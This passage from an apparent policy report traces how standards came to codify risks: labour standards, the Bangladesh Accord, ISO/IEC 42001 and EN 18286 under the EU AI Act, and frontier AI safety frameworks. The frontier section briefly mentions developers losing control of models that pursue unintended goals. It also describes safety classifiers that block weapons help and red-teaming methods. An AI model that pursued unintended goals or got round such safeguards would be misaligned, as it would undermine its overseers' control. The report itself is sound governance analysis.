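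The compromise has proved hard to reopen. In 2017 the Swedish standards body proposed a permanent ISO committee on social responsibility. *Three important ISO developments* (2017), from the international employers' federation, IOE, urged members to lobby against this "terrible proposal". The French body made another attempt in 2020. The ILO's *Statement of the International Labour Office on ISO/TS/P 289* (2020) warned that revision could undo the consensus and asked national bodies to refuse. The international union confederation and leading human-rights groups also opposed revision, according to USCIB, the American business council for which Greene worked. Employers feared that a new committee would write certifiable standards, while the ILO feared that a committee in which unions and employers had no vote would write a text that departed from ILO conventions.

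### ISO 45001 and the quarrel with the ILO

The ILO helped write ISO 26000 under a formal agreement signed in 2005, and it encouraged national bodies to vote for the standard. Its relations with ISO over workplace safety were much worse. According to ILO (2001), an ISO workshop in Geneva in 1996 concluded that ISO should stop work on safety management systems and that the ILO was the better body to write international rules. The British Standards Institution (BSI) proposed an ISO standard anyway. The proposal failed by three votes in April 2000, after unions lobbied national standards bodies against it, according to IndustriALL, a global union federation.

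Two other texts filled the gap. Thirteen organisations, most of them certification companies or national standards bodies, had already published OHSAS 18001 in 1999, a safety standard that auditors could certify against. In 2001 the ILO published guidelines that companies could follow without outside certification. EHS Today's *Will ILO Take the Lead on OSH Management Systems?* pointed out that the failed vote left countries to develop different rules, which was the problem ISO existed to solve. Companies mostly chose certification. Eastern Research Group's *Occupational Health and Safety Management Systems* (2023), written for the US Department of Labor, reports 3,898 certificates for OHSAS 18001 and its equivalents in 2003 and more than 92,000 in 2011.

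In 2007 the ILO's governing body asked ISO to stay out of occupational health and safety. BSI made the fourth proposal for an ISO standard in February 2013, and the ILO objected again. ISHN's *International Labour Organization expresses concerns with an ISO occupational health and safety* reproduces Steele's reply. Steele argued that governments alone decide whether a voluntary standard becomes part of their regulations, that ISO writes for organisations while the ILO writes for states, and that only ISO's members could decide what ISO worked on. The members approved the project. That year ISO and the ILO also agreed that the standard must not conflict with international labour standards and that the ILO would take an effective part in writing it.

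The most serious dispute was over who counts as a "workers' representative". If the term covered anyone on a safety committee, a factory could show an auditor that it consults its workforce even if the personnel manager had picked the committee's worker members. Under an ILO convention of 1971, the representatives would have to come from a union or be freely elected by the staff. PSI, a federation of public-service unions, accused the ISO committee of ignoring that convention. It also complained that the ILO had too few delegates to keep up with several drafting groups meeting at once, and that ISO's editors could change the meaning of the text unseen.

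The unions took their case to the national standards bodies, which had the votes.

| Date issued | Draft | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | Committee draft | Failed in October 2014, with 17 of 47 bodies against and about 2,500 comments |
| March 2015 | Second committee draft | Moved to the enquiry stage that autumn |
| November 2015 | Enquiry draft | Failed in May 2016, with about 3,000 comments |
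| May 2017 | Second enquiry draft | Passed in July 2017 |
| November 2017 | Final draft | Passed |
| March 2018 | ISO 45001 | Published |

France, Germany, Japan and the United States were among the countries that voted against the first draft. PSI (2016) welcomed the second defeat and called for the ILO to write the standard instead. EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks, reports in *What consequences of the negative vote on the ISO 45001 draft standard?* that 114 experts met in Canada the next month to go through the comments and argued at length over the definition of a worker. ISO's leadership had always described the project as support for the ILO's work. In ISO's *Workplace safety standard gets expert treatment* (2015), its acting Secretary-General, Kevin McKinley, calls it "an important complement" to the ILO's labour standards.

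Drafting took four years and nine months, 21 months over its three-year schedule. The two rejected drafts added about 26 months, counting from the issue of each failed draft to the issue of its replacement, so without the rejections the project would probably have finished on time. The recognition lag was much longer, at almost 17 years from the 1996 workshop.

The final text did not fully satisfy either unions or employers. It adds a section on worker participation to the structure ISO requires for all its management-system standards. But the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) points out in *ISO 45001* that the standard does not mention unions or require employers to provide free protective equipment or safety training. The employers' federation had called the 2017 draft "problematic" for different reasons. Holders of OHSAS 18001 certificates eventually had until September 2021 to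 switch, the closest equivalent to an in-force date for ISO 45001. ISO now has a working group on revising the standard.

Eastern Research Group found little scientific evidence on whether such standards make workplaces safer. *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024), a later study of OHSAS 18001 in the United States, found that safer workplaces were more likely to seek the certificate, a selection problem that also complicates research on data security. Even so, certified workplaces had about a fifth fewer injuries and illnesses than similar uncertified ones. American workplaces already face government safety inspectors, so the effect may not carry over to countries where a certificate is the only check.

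### Human rights and modern slavery

In June 2011 the UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under these principles, a company should carry out human-rights due diligence, which means looking for harm it may be causing or contributing to, including through its suppliers, preventing or reducing that harm, and reporting what it did.

GRI, a reporting body founded in 1997, added due diligence to the standards that apply to everyone who reports under them in October 2021, ten years and four months after the UN endorsed its Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. It had consulted on a draft in the summer of 2020. GRI's own reorganisation probably contributed to the delay, since it had replaced its guidelines with formal standards only in 2016 and then had to reopen the most general of them. A company that claims to follow the revised standards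 in full must describe its human-rights commitments and how it remedies harm. The revision applied to reports published from January 2023, but only companies that choose GRI have to comply.

SA8000 took even longer to respond to the Guiding Principles. The revised version appeared on 1 January 2026, and SAI names the Principles among the developments that led to it. Certified factories must move to the new version to keep their certificates, according to SAI's *What has changed in the SA8000:2026 Standard?* (2026).

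ISO does not yet have a standard on forced labour. The ILO adopted a protocol in June 2014 that commits states to support due diligence by companies against forced labour, and ISO's project on modern slavery, ISO 37200, began on 20 June 2023, according to DIN's *Managing the risk of modern slavery*. The recognition lag was nine years. Rowe's *ISO 37200* reports that the draft was open for comment until 2 February 2026. In June 2026, about three years into the project, ISO's *Managing the risk of modern slavery* still listed it as a draft on which voting had closed. ISO normally expects a text to have reached its final ballot by then. The drafters could build on a British standard from 2022. Like ISO 26000, the text offers only guidance, so publication would not codify the risk.

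### The Bangladesh Accord

On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka that housed five clothing factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Cracks had appeared the day before, but managers ordered the workers back inside. Auditors had visited at least two of the factories under a European retailers' code of conduct, which did not cover the structure of the building.

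By 15 May, brands including H&M and Inditex, the owner of Zara, had signed the five-year Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI. Independent engineers would inspect the factories and publish their findings. The brands paid for the inspections, had to make sure their suppliers could afford the repairs, and had to stop buying from any factory that refused to make them. If a brand broke its promises, the unions could take it to arbitration and ask a court to enforce the award.

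Like the ISSB's 20 months, the three weeks understate how long the work took, because much of the text already existed. Unions and labour-rights groups had drawn up a safety agreement after a factory fire near Dhaka killed 29 people in December 2010. PVH, which owns Calvin Klein, signed it in March 2012 and the German retailer Tchibo that September, but it could not take effect until four companies had signed. For more than a year the other brands had preferred their own audit programmes. They changed their minds because of the Rana Plaza collapse, after which searchers found their labels in the rubble and the unions set a deadline for signing.

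A contract also needs agreement only from those who sign it. Seventeen standards bodies were able to block the first draft of ISO 45001, whereas the brands that disliked the Accord stayed out of it. Walmart and Gap objected to the legal liability and set up a separate programme with other North American companies that July. The Accord also covered only fire, electrical and structural safety, in one industry and one country, and had a national building code to measure against. The signatories could leave wages, working hours and the definition of a workers' representative for later. They could also postpone the practical details, giving themselves 45 days to write an implementation plan and settling the inspection standards later in 2013.

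The Accord eventually had more than 200 signatories and covered about 1,600 factories. Its inspectors found tens of thousands of hazards, and by 2018 the factories had corrected more than 80% of those found in the first round. Unlike in an ordinary audit, the factory did not choose or pay its inspector, everyone could read the report, and a brand that kept buying from a dangerous supplier risked a claim. The unions brought two arbitration cases in 2016, and both brands settled, one for $2.3 million.

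The Accord did not cover workers in other countries, or those in Bangladeshi workshops that supplied its factories without appearing on any brand's list. Brands and unions extended the model to Pakistan only in 2023, more than ten years after the fire at Ali Enterprises.

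## General AI risks: ISO/IEC 42001 and the first EU harmonised standard

Only the companies and unions that signed the Bangladesh Accord had to agree to it, whereas most AI standards have come from committees in which dozens of countries vote. ISO and IEC published a certifiable standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023, about six years after they set up a committee on AI. The first European standard written to support the EU's AI Act, EN 18286, was ready in July 2026, more than three years after the European Commission asked for it. By then lawmakers had agreed to postpone the rules it supports.

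### Six years at ISO and IEC

ISO and IEC created their joint AI committee, SC 42, in 2017, before any major government had proposed a general law on AI. One of its early tasks was defining terms, since a requirement for "AI systems" is hard to apply until people agree on what counts as one. It published its definitions as ISO/IEC 22989 in July 2022.

SC 42's guidance on risk, ISO/IEC 23894, followed in February 2023. It adapts ISO's general advice on risk management to AI and describes where AI risks tend to arise, such as in training data or systems whose decisions nobody can explain. Like ISO 26000, it contains only recommendations, so it doesn't codify the risk.

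ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements that an auditor can check. It was published six years after its committee, SC 42, was created, but drafting may have taken less time because SC 42 did not start with this text. Information security specialists needed about 12 years to get from a British code of practice to ISO/IEC 27001, though SC 42 could reuse the form of that standard. No law makes ISO/IEC 42001 compulsory, so it has no clear in-force date. Companies mostly seek the certificate to satisfy customers.

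### What ISO/IEC 42001 leaves to the company

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applications. To comply with ISO/IEC 42001, it goes through much the same cycle as under ISO/IEC 27001, with an annex of 38 controls for AI. It must also adopt an AI policy and separately assess how the software could affect applicants and society.

The company also decides how much risk is acceptable. If the software wrongly rejects qualified women more often than qualified men, one seller might tolerate a gap of two percentage points and another a gap of ten. An auditor could certify both if each had tested its software against its own limit and acted on the result. Discrimination law might forbid the larger gap, but ISO/IEC 42001 sets no numerical limit.

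The European Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act because the two have different aims and define "risk" differently. In ISO's management standards, risk is the effect of uncertainty, which for the software company could include losing a contract. In the AI Act, it is the probability and severity of harm. A company could therefore run a sound ISO system while spending much of its effort on dangers to itself.

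### The request and the missed deadlines

The Commission released a draft request for AI standards on 20 May 2022, about a year after it proposed the AI Act. It adopted the request on 22 May 2023 and asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver by 30 April 2025, according to a timeline by Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2023). The two bodies gave the work to their joint AI committee, JTC 21. The Act's final text appeared only in July 2024, so for more than a year the drafters were interpreting a law that could still change.

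JTC 21 missed the deadline. In June 2025 the Commission issued an amended request that matched the final Act and allowed until 31 August 2025, which JTC 21 also missed. The expected completion date had been moving for some time:

| Date of forecast | Who made it | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | European Commission, in its request | April 2025 |
| August 2024 | Chair of JTC 21 | End of 2025 |
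| November 2024 | Chair of JTC 21 | Late 2025 or early 2026 |
| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC | 2026 for some standards |
| May 2025 | Press reports of an internal timeline | Most soon after August 2026, the rest much later |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC | Last quarter of 2026 for the main standards |

The forecasts do not all cover exactly the same standards, but in the 14 months from August 2024 to October 2025, the expected completion date slipped by almost a year. The committee therefore came only a few months closer to finishing.

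In April 2025, CEN and CENELEC defended the extra time, saying it would let the standards reflect the state of the art and "ensure consensus from the European stakeholders" (Kroet, 2025, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*). That February, about a dozen Commission officials had reviewed every draft and found problems that faster voting would not have fixed. These concerned the level of technical detail, the scope and structure of the standards, and how the standards fitted together.

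The AI Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" when standards are late or inadequate. In February 2026, the Commission told the European Ombudsman that it did not plan to use this power for the time being, partly because it valued the agreement of industry and civil society, but that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

### The October 2025 measures

A draft European standard, like a draft ISO standard, normally goes through a working group, a public enquiry in which national bodies vote and comment, and a formal vote on the revised text.

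Between 14 and 16 October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC changed this procedure for the AI standards. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the work to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the texts for information and final comments. The boards also allowed a standard to be published after a positive enquiry, without a formal vote.

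CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* defends the package as exceptional and temporary, and as a balance between speed and inclusiveness. It notes that the enquiry remains open to all national members and stakeholders, and that organisations representing small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers were consulted on the decision. If a standard skips the formal vote, JTC 21 will address the enquiry comments in the next version, and will start work on that version as soon as the current one is published.

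That last promise is weaker than it sounds, because a serious gap that a consumer group spots during the enquiry can stay in the published standard until the revision is ready. Meanwhile, companies could gain a presumption of conformity by following the flawed text. The remaining safeguard is the Commission, which must check each standard before citing it in the Official Journal.

The measures may not be entirely temporary either. CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process* describes a wider reform that will apply to all new projects. After a positive enquiry, a committee will have six weeks to choose between publication, a formal vote and another procedure. If it does not reply, CEN will publish the standard.

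### The break with ISO and IEC

European and international committees often develop a standard in parallel. One group writes the text, both memberships vote on it, and the result becomes both a European and an international standard. This spares companies from following two texts, but it depends on both sides using compatible procedures.

*EU AI standard setters' pause of consensus process has international fallout* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that ISO and IEC decided against developing two important AI Act standards in this way after the October measures. The United States and other countries also opposed CEN's leadership of the work. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American policy group, argued that standards written without open consensus could become trade barriers and that multinational companies would face diverging requirements.

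The shortcut was probably not the only cause. European countries vote in both the ISO/IEC committee and JTC 21, while the United States votes only in the ISO/IEC committee, so Americans already had a reason to resist European leadership. The Commission had also concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 did not meet the Act's needs, and some Europeans supported the break because a text that satisfies the whole world may not satisfy EU law.

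### Who writes the standards

The October measures gave a smaller group more of the drafting. Outsiders were already objecting that they could not see who the drafters were. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about the secrecy around JTC 21. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' employers, the clients of any consultants, and the minutes of meetings.

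The Commission replied that it did not hold this information. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and a code of conduct forbids participants from revealing one another's affiliations without consent. The Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This is some evidence against the charge that technology companies dominate the committee, but outsiders cannot check the answers, and the figure does not show who did most of the drafting.

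The two sides also disagreed about the law. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public must have access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The Commission argued that drafts and minutes do not become law before a standard is cited, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted in an April 2026 letter that the court had not ruled on agendas and minutes (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026).

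Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but urged it to press the standards bodies for more transparent procedures. The complaint predates the October measures by three months, so her decision does not cover them, although membership matters more in a smaller drafting group.

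### EN 18286, step by step

EN 18286 sets out a quality management system for companies that provide AI systems. It was already close to its enquiry when the boards adopted the October measures, so it was probably not one of the six drafts that went to the small group. It also seems to have gone through the formal vote, since iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists an approval vote that closed on 11 June 2026.

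| Step | Date | Time since the adopted request |
|---|---|---|
| Commission adopts its request | 22 May 2023 | – |
| Public enquiry opens | 30 October 2025 | 2 years 5 months |
| Approval vote closes | 11 June 2026 | 3 years |
| CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard | 12 July 2026 | 3 years 1 month |
| Official Journal reference takes effect | 14 October 2026 | 3 years 4 months |

Nearly four-fifths of the time between request and adoption passed before the public enquiry opened. Consultation and voting took a little over eight months, and the Commission's final check took another three. The enquiry date comes from Longterm Wiki, and the adoption and citation dates come from Digital Policy Alert.

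Drafting therefore took about 3.1 years, or 3.4 to publication in the Official Journal. As in the earlier cases, the figure depends on the starting point. Counting from JTC 21's first meeting in June 2021 gives five years and one month to adoption. Counting from September 2024, when the committee reported that all its projects under the request had received formal approval, gives only 22 months. The request is the fairest starting point because it gave the committee a defined task and a deadline.

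The recognition lag was three years and three months if measured from the Commission's February 2020 white paper, which proposed compulsory requirements for high-risk AI. Recognition and drafting together took almost six and a half years.

### What EN 18286 covers

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. High-risk uses include law enforcement, critical infrastructure and hiring, such as software that ranks job applications. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has already done part of the work. In *EN 18286*, a webinar for the British certification company BSI, Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) compare the standard of that name with ISO/IEC 42001 and find that the two overlap heavily on leadership, planning, documents and internal review.

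The main difference from ISO/IEC 42001 is that EN 18286 requires evidence for each AI system. A company must show how it turned the legal requirements into a design, what tests the system passed before release and how the company monitors it for problems afterwards. The company also needs procedures for reporting serious incidents and dealing with regulators, which ISO/IEC 42001 does not cover. In EN 18286, "quality" means meeting legal requirements, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas in ISO's general vocabulary it means meeting the requirements of customers and other interested parties.

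EN 18286 is still a management-system standard. It requires the company to test its software but does not specify how accurate the rankings must be or how large a gap between men and women is acceptable. A separate draft covers product risk management. That draft was still at an early stage when EN 18286 went out for enquiry in October 2025, so commenters had to judge the central text without seeing one of the most important texts it relies on.

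It also does not cover the dangers particular to frontier AI, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. General-purpose models have their own chapter in the AI Act, and the Commission had not requested any standards for it by October 2026. Companies outside the high-risk category may still use EN 18286, but Naderi and colleagues estimate that an auditor could assess only about 47% of its clauses for such a company as written. Another 37% could be assessed after reinterpretation, and the remaining 16% or so lose their meaning without the legal duties behind them. BSI sells certification, so if anything it has an interest in a generous estimate.

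### How late standards moved the law

The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring were due to apply from 2 August 2026. If that date had held, companies would have had to comply three weeks after EN 18286 was adopted, and the presumption of conformity would have begun ten weeks after the rules took effect.

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules as part of a package to simplify digital rules, described in ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). The rules would have started to apply a set time after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were ready, or on a fixed final date if that came sooner. This would have protected companies from having to comply without guidance. It would also have let slow drafting postpone the rules, and some of the experts on the drafting committee work for companies that the law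 regulates.

Parliament and Council chose fixed dates instead, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) puts the new date for high-risk uses at 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which made the changes, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline for high-risk uses.

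The regulation *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) attributes the heavier than expected burden on companies partly to the "delayed preparation of standards". It also cites national governments' delays in setting up their authorities and systems for checking products. Without standards, companies would have had to interpret general legal requirements for themselves.

EN 18286 benefited most from the delay. Its in-force lag, counted from adoption to December 2027, is now almost 17 months instead of three weeks. But people wrongly rejected by hiring software will wait 16 months longer for the law's safeguards.

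### The remaining standards

EN 18286 was the only harmonised standard for the AI Act by 21 October 2026, when the European Parliament's researchers updated their timeline, European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The rest were still in development, a year after the boards had set a target of the last quarter of 2026. The October measures had therefore not yet produced a harmonised standard. The main drafts would settle many of the practical questions that EN 18286 leaves open:

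| Draft | Subject | What the seller of hiring software needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Which harms to look for, and when the remaining risk is acceptable |
| prEN 18284 | Data governance | Whether past applications are suitable training data |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | What to record, and how a recruiter can overrule the software |
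| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | How to measure errors in the rankings |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | How to protect the software from tampering |

Even the draft on accuracy may not contain many thresholds. Pouget and colleagues compare AI with food safety, where experts can set a maximum amount of lead for a type of food and laboratories can test for it. High-risk AI has too many uses for a single limit to work, and there aren't decades of experience to draw on as there are for food. They expect the standards to describe processes that depend on expert judgement, which would make two auditors more likely to reach different conclusions about the same product.

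The new dates leave little room for further delay. EN 18286 was cited in the Official Journal eleven and a half months after its enquiry began. At that pace, a draft would have to enter enquiry by 18 December 2026 to be cited by the time the rules for hiring software begin to apply. Skipping the formal vote would save some time, but the Commission would still have to check the text. If a standard is late again, the law will apply without it, unless lawmakers change the dates a second time.

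## Frontier AI: what had been written by late 2026

Like EN 18286, the other European drafts for the AI Act are meant for products such as hiring software, and in late 2026 there was still no published standard for the dangers particular to frontier AI. Other texts had filled part of the gap. Developers had written safety policies, the European Commission had organised a code of practice, and three American states had passed laws requiring large developers to publish their policies. Formal standards work started late, and none of the three most relevant projects has announced a target date.

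### The risks, and how a company framework handles them

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, surveyed its members' policies in June 2025. Every policy covered at least two of three risks. The first two are that a model might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or help them attack critical computer systems. The third is that developers might lose control of a model because it pursues goals they never intended or automates AI research faster than people can supervise.

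The policies concentrate on cases where the model gives an attacker something that existing tools such as search engines do not, where there is a credible path to severe harm, and where the damage would be sudden or irreversible. Severe here means harm to many people or losses of tens of billions of dollars. The policies leave out many other harms. Some researchers use a wider list, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) includes biased outputs that deepen inequality.

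A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards they trigger. One threshold in Anthropic's 2025 policy was the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, make and use a weapon of mass destruction. The policy required a model at that level to have protection against misuse, including separate AI programs that check conversations as they happen and block help with weapons. It also required stronger security, because a thief who copied the model could run it without those checks. In May 2025 Anthropic applied both safeguards to Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but its tests could no longer rule that out.

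After adding safeguards, the developer has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Meta's 2025 framework sorted models into moderate, high and critical risk and tied the result to a decision to release the model, withhold it or stop developing it. The forum found that developers disagree about what to compare a model with when deciding this.

Suppose that 1,000 people a year try to make a biological weapon and each has a one-in-100,000 chance of success, so the chance of at least one success in a year is about 1%. A new model raises that to 2%, and its developer decides that one extra percentage point is tolerable. The next developer compares its model with a world that already contains the first one, and also adds a point. After five releases the yearly risk is 6%, although no company added more than one point. The forum calls this "risk creep". Measuring every model against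 the original 1% would prevent it, but a company that did so might have to hold back a model while its competitors released theirs. The forum treats the choice of baseline as an open question, and its members have some reason to leave it open because a fixed baseline would constrain them.

### From company policies to the Code of Practice

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, published a guide to such policies at about the same time. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish frameworks with thresholds, and would not develop or release a model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. Nobody can enforce these promises. By April 2025, 12 developers had published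 frameworks, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Its publications list shows four technical reports on developers' frontier AI safety frameworks between April and August 2025, covering capability tests, thresholds, safeguards and outside assessment. A fifth, on cyber risks, followed in February 2026. The reports describe and compare what developers do, and a company can belong to the forum without following them. Like the TCFD's climate recommendations, they give later drafters a shared structure and vocabulary but do not codify the risk.

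The European Union went further with its AI Act, which set duties for developers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2025 and required a code of practice by 2 May 2025 to explain how to meet them. The Commission's AI Office invited participants, chose 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, and opened the drafting on 30 September 2024 with nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities and campaign groups. The chairs published drafts in November and December 2024 and March 2025, and the final Code on 10 July 2025.

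Drafting the Code took nine months and ten days and ended ten weeks after the legal deadline, while EN 18286 took more than three years. National standards bodies had no vote on the Code, so they could not send it back as they had the drafts of ISO 45001. The chairs decided how to deal with objections, and the Commission judged the Code adequate three weeks after publication. The chairs could also build on the company frameworks, which were by then up to two years old.

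The Code's chapter on safety and security applies only to the most capable models. It covers weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation of people. A company that signs must write a framework, test its models, explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The company still chooses how much risk it will accept, much as it does under ISO/IEC 42001, but it has to justify that choice to a regulator.

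Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other developers must show it another way. The Act's duties for these developers took effect 23 days after the Code was published, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

The Code is the closest that frontier risks have come to being codified, because it contains commitments that someone can check a company against. But a regulator commissioned and approved it, so this report does not count it as a standard. For the same reason, the nine months it took are a poor measure of how fast a private standard-setting body would have worked.

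### What the frameworks and the risk standards each lack

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with international risk standards, including ISO 31000 (general risk management), its AI counterpart ISO/IEC 23894, and ISO 14971 (medical devices).

The frameworks include several practices that the general standards lack or rarely mention. Some companies run a quick early test on every model and do a full assessment only if the result is worrying, which saves effort when there are many dangers to check. The frameworks also provide for outside testing, channels for reporting serious incidents, and staged release, in which a few users get a model before everyone else. ISO/IEC 23894 contains little on these safeguards because its drafters had single-purpose AI systems in mind.

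The standards are stronger on reasoning, because they define risk and require an organisation to explain why it set a limit where it did. ISO 14971 defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Aviation regulators apply the same idea with numbers, allowing fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Engineers can work towards such a limit because they have records of how often parts fail. Frontier developers have no comparable history of AI-assisted attacks, so their thresholds are mostly descriptions of what a model must not be able to do.

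A description makes it hard to tell how much danger a test result represents. Suppose a model scores 70% on a virology exam and its developer's threshold is 80%. The developer can say that the model is below the threshold, but not how much more likely an attack would be at 70% than at 50%, or whether 80% on that exam is as dangerous as crossing the threshold for cyber attacks. Ziosi and colleagues found that the frameworks seldom connect their tests to the probability or severity of real harm.

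ISO 31000 sets out a process for identifying risks that covers their sources, possible events, the people affected and the limits of what is known. A company's framework usually begins with a short list of dangers and tests for those, though Meta's also provides for workshops with outside experts to find new ones. Starting from a list lets a company focus quickly on the worst known dangers, but makes it less likely to find unforeseen ones.

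The comparison covers only what companies published, and a company may justify its thresholds more fully in private. Several of the researchers work for organisations that promote or write AI standards, so their recommendation to combine the two approaches is unsurprising. Their specific findings are easy to check, though, because all the documents are public. They also identify the pace of change as the main difficulty for any committee that attempts the combination. ISO reviews its standards every five years, whereas Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each revised their frameworks within two years of the first ones.

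### Three formal projects

Three projects open in 2026 come closest to the subject:

| Project | Body | Latest known stage | Target date |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCITS 594202x, on the unique risks of frontier AI | INCITS, United States | Call for participants, June 2026 | None announced |
| Safety of AI models, systems and applications | SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee on AI | Preliminary item, May 2026 | None announced |
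| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, on testing AI that generates text | SC 42 | Approved project with a working draft, June 2026 | None announced |

Only INCITS 594202x is specifically about frontier AI. INCITS writes American information technology standards and is accredited by ANSI, the US national standards body. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), published on 16 June, invited companies, officials, academics and campaigners to join the project. The project is to produce a framework covering every stage of managing risks such as advanced cyber attacks and biological threats, which is roughly what Ziosi and colleagues had proposed eight months earlier.

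The Frontier Model Forum supports the project, and its executive director, Chris Meserole, said the standard would help risk management keep pace with the technology. The Forum's involvement gives the committee access to the people who wrote the company frameworks, but it also gives the regulated companies a strong position in the drafting. The balance between them and other participants will depend on how many others have time to take part. The INCITS committee on AI represents the United States in SC 42, so it could later propose its text as an international standard, as the British did with BS 7799.

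The recognition lag is just under 25 months if it runs from the Seoul commitments to ANSI's announcement. It is about 31 months if it runs from the declaration that 28 countries and the EU signed at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, which warned of catastrophic harm from frontier AI and called for risk-based policies. The Seoul date is the better starting point because the companies and governments there agreed on a specific kind of rule, with thresholds and consequences.

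SC 42's item on safety is only preliminary, so national bodies have not yet voted on whether to start a project. Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026), the notes to a podcast from May, calls the item new and names Gealy as its leader. Gealy works for SaferAI, a French non-profit, and co-wrote the comparison with Ziosi. He also edits ISO/IEC 42119-8 and co-edits the European standard on AI risk management. Having one person in these roles should help keep the texts consistent. It may also mean that few qualified people are available, which matters because an ISO project cannot start unless enough countries promise experts.

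ISO/IEC 42119-8 has advanced furthest. Singapore is a leading sponsor and presented it at a meeting there of more than 250 experts from over 35 countries in April 2026, according to InDiplomacy (2026). The project started on 12 September 2025, according to *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8*, the project record of the German standards body, DIN. In June 2026 ISO still listed it at the first stage after project approval. If ISO's usual 36-month limit applies, the committee has until September 2028 to reach the approval stage.

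The project covers two ways of testing systems that answer written prompts with text. Benchmarking gives every system the same questions and scores the answers against a fixed key. In red teaming, people or other AI models try to provoke harmful answers and change their approach as they learn what works. Benchmarking makes systems easy to compare, but red teaming is better at finding faults that nobody anticipated.

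BSI's proposal, *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, rules out setting numbers such as a minimum quantity of prompts. Two testers could therefore both say they had followed the specification, yet have very different chances of finding a rare fault. If a model gives a dangerous answer to three prompts in every 1,000, a test of 100 random prompts would miss the fault about 74% of the time, and a test of 1,000 about 5% of the time. A determined attacker also doesn't choose prompts at random, so a clean result is weaker evidence of safety against deliberate misuse than these percentages suggest.

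The proposal mentions mostly everyday dangers, such as invented facts, toxic language, bias and leaks of sensitive data. It leaves out some technical attacks, including tampering with a model's training data. Frontier developers could use its methods to test whether their safeguards hold, but the specification would not identify which capabilities are dangerous. It will also be a Technical Specification rather than a full standard.

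Governments' testing institutes are working on the same problem. Institutes in nine countries and the EU formed a network in 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network completed its first guidance on good practice in July 2026. This guidance is not a standard, but the proposal for ISO/IEC 42119-8 cites the institutes' earlier joint tests as a model, so their methods already have a route into ISO's work.

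### Laws that came before the standards

California passed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They must also explain how their framework takes account of national standards, international standards and practices the industry agrees on. In 2026 there were no national or international standards written specifically for frontier AI, so developers have had to rely on general standards and on one another's practice. When INCITS publishes its standard, the existing law will require developers to explain how they use it.

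Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, call SB 53 a response to an evidence dilemma. A detailed rule could lock in a bad policy because the technology changes quickly, but waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. California therefore lets companies design their own safeguards and requires them to disclose the evidence, which lawmakers can use to write better rules later. A year after the law passed, the state still had to settle how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports. *Trust but Verify* also calls for a stronger supply of independent assessors.

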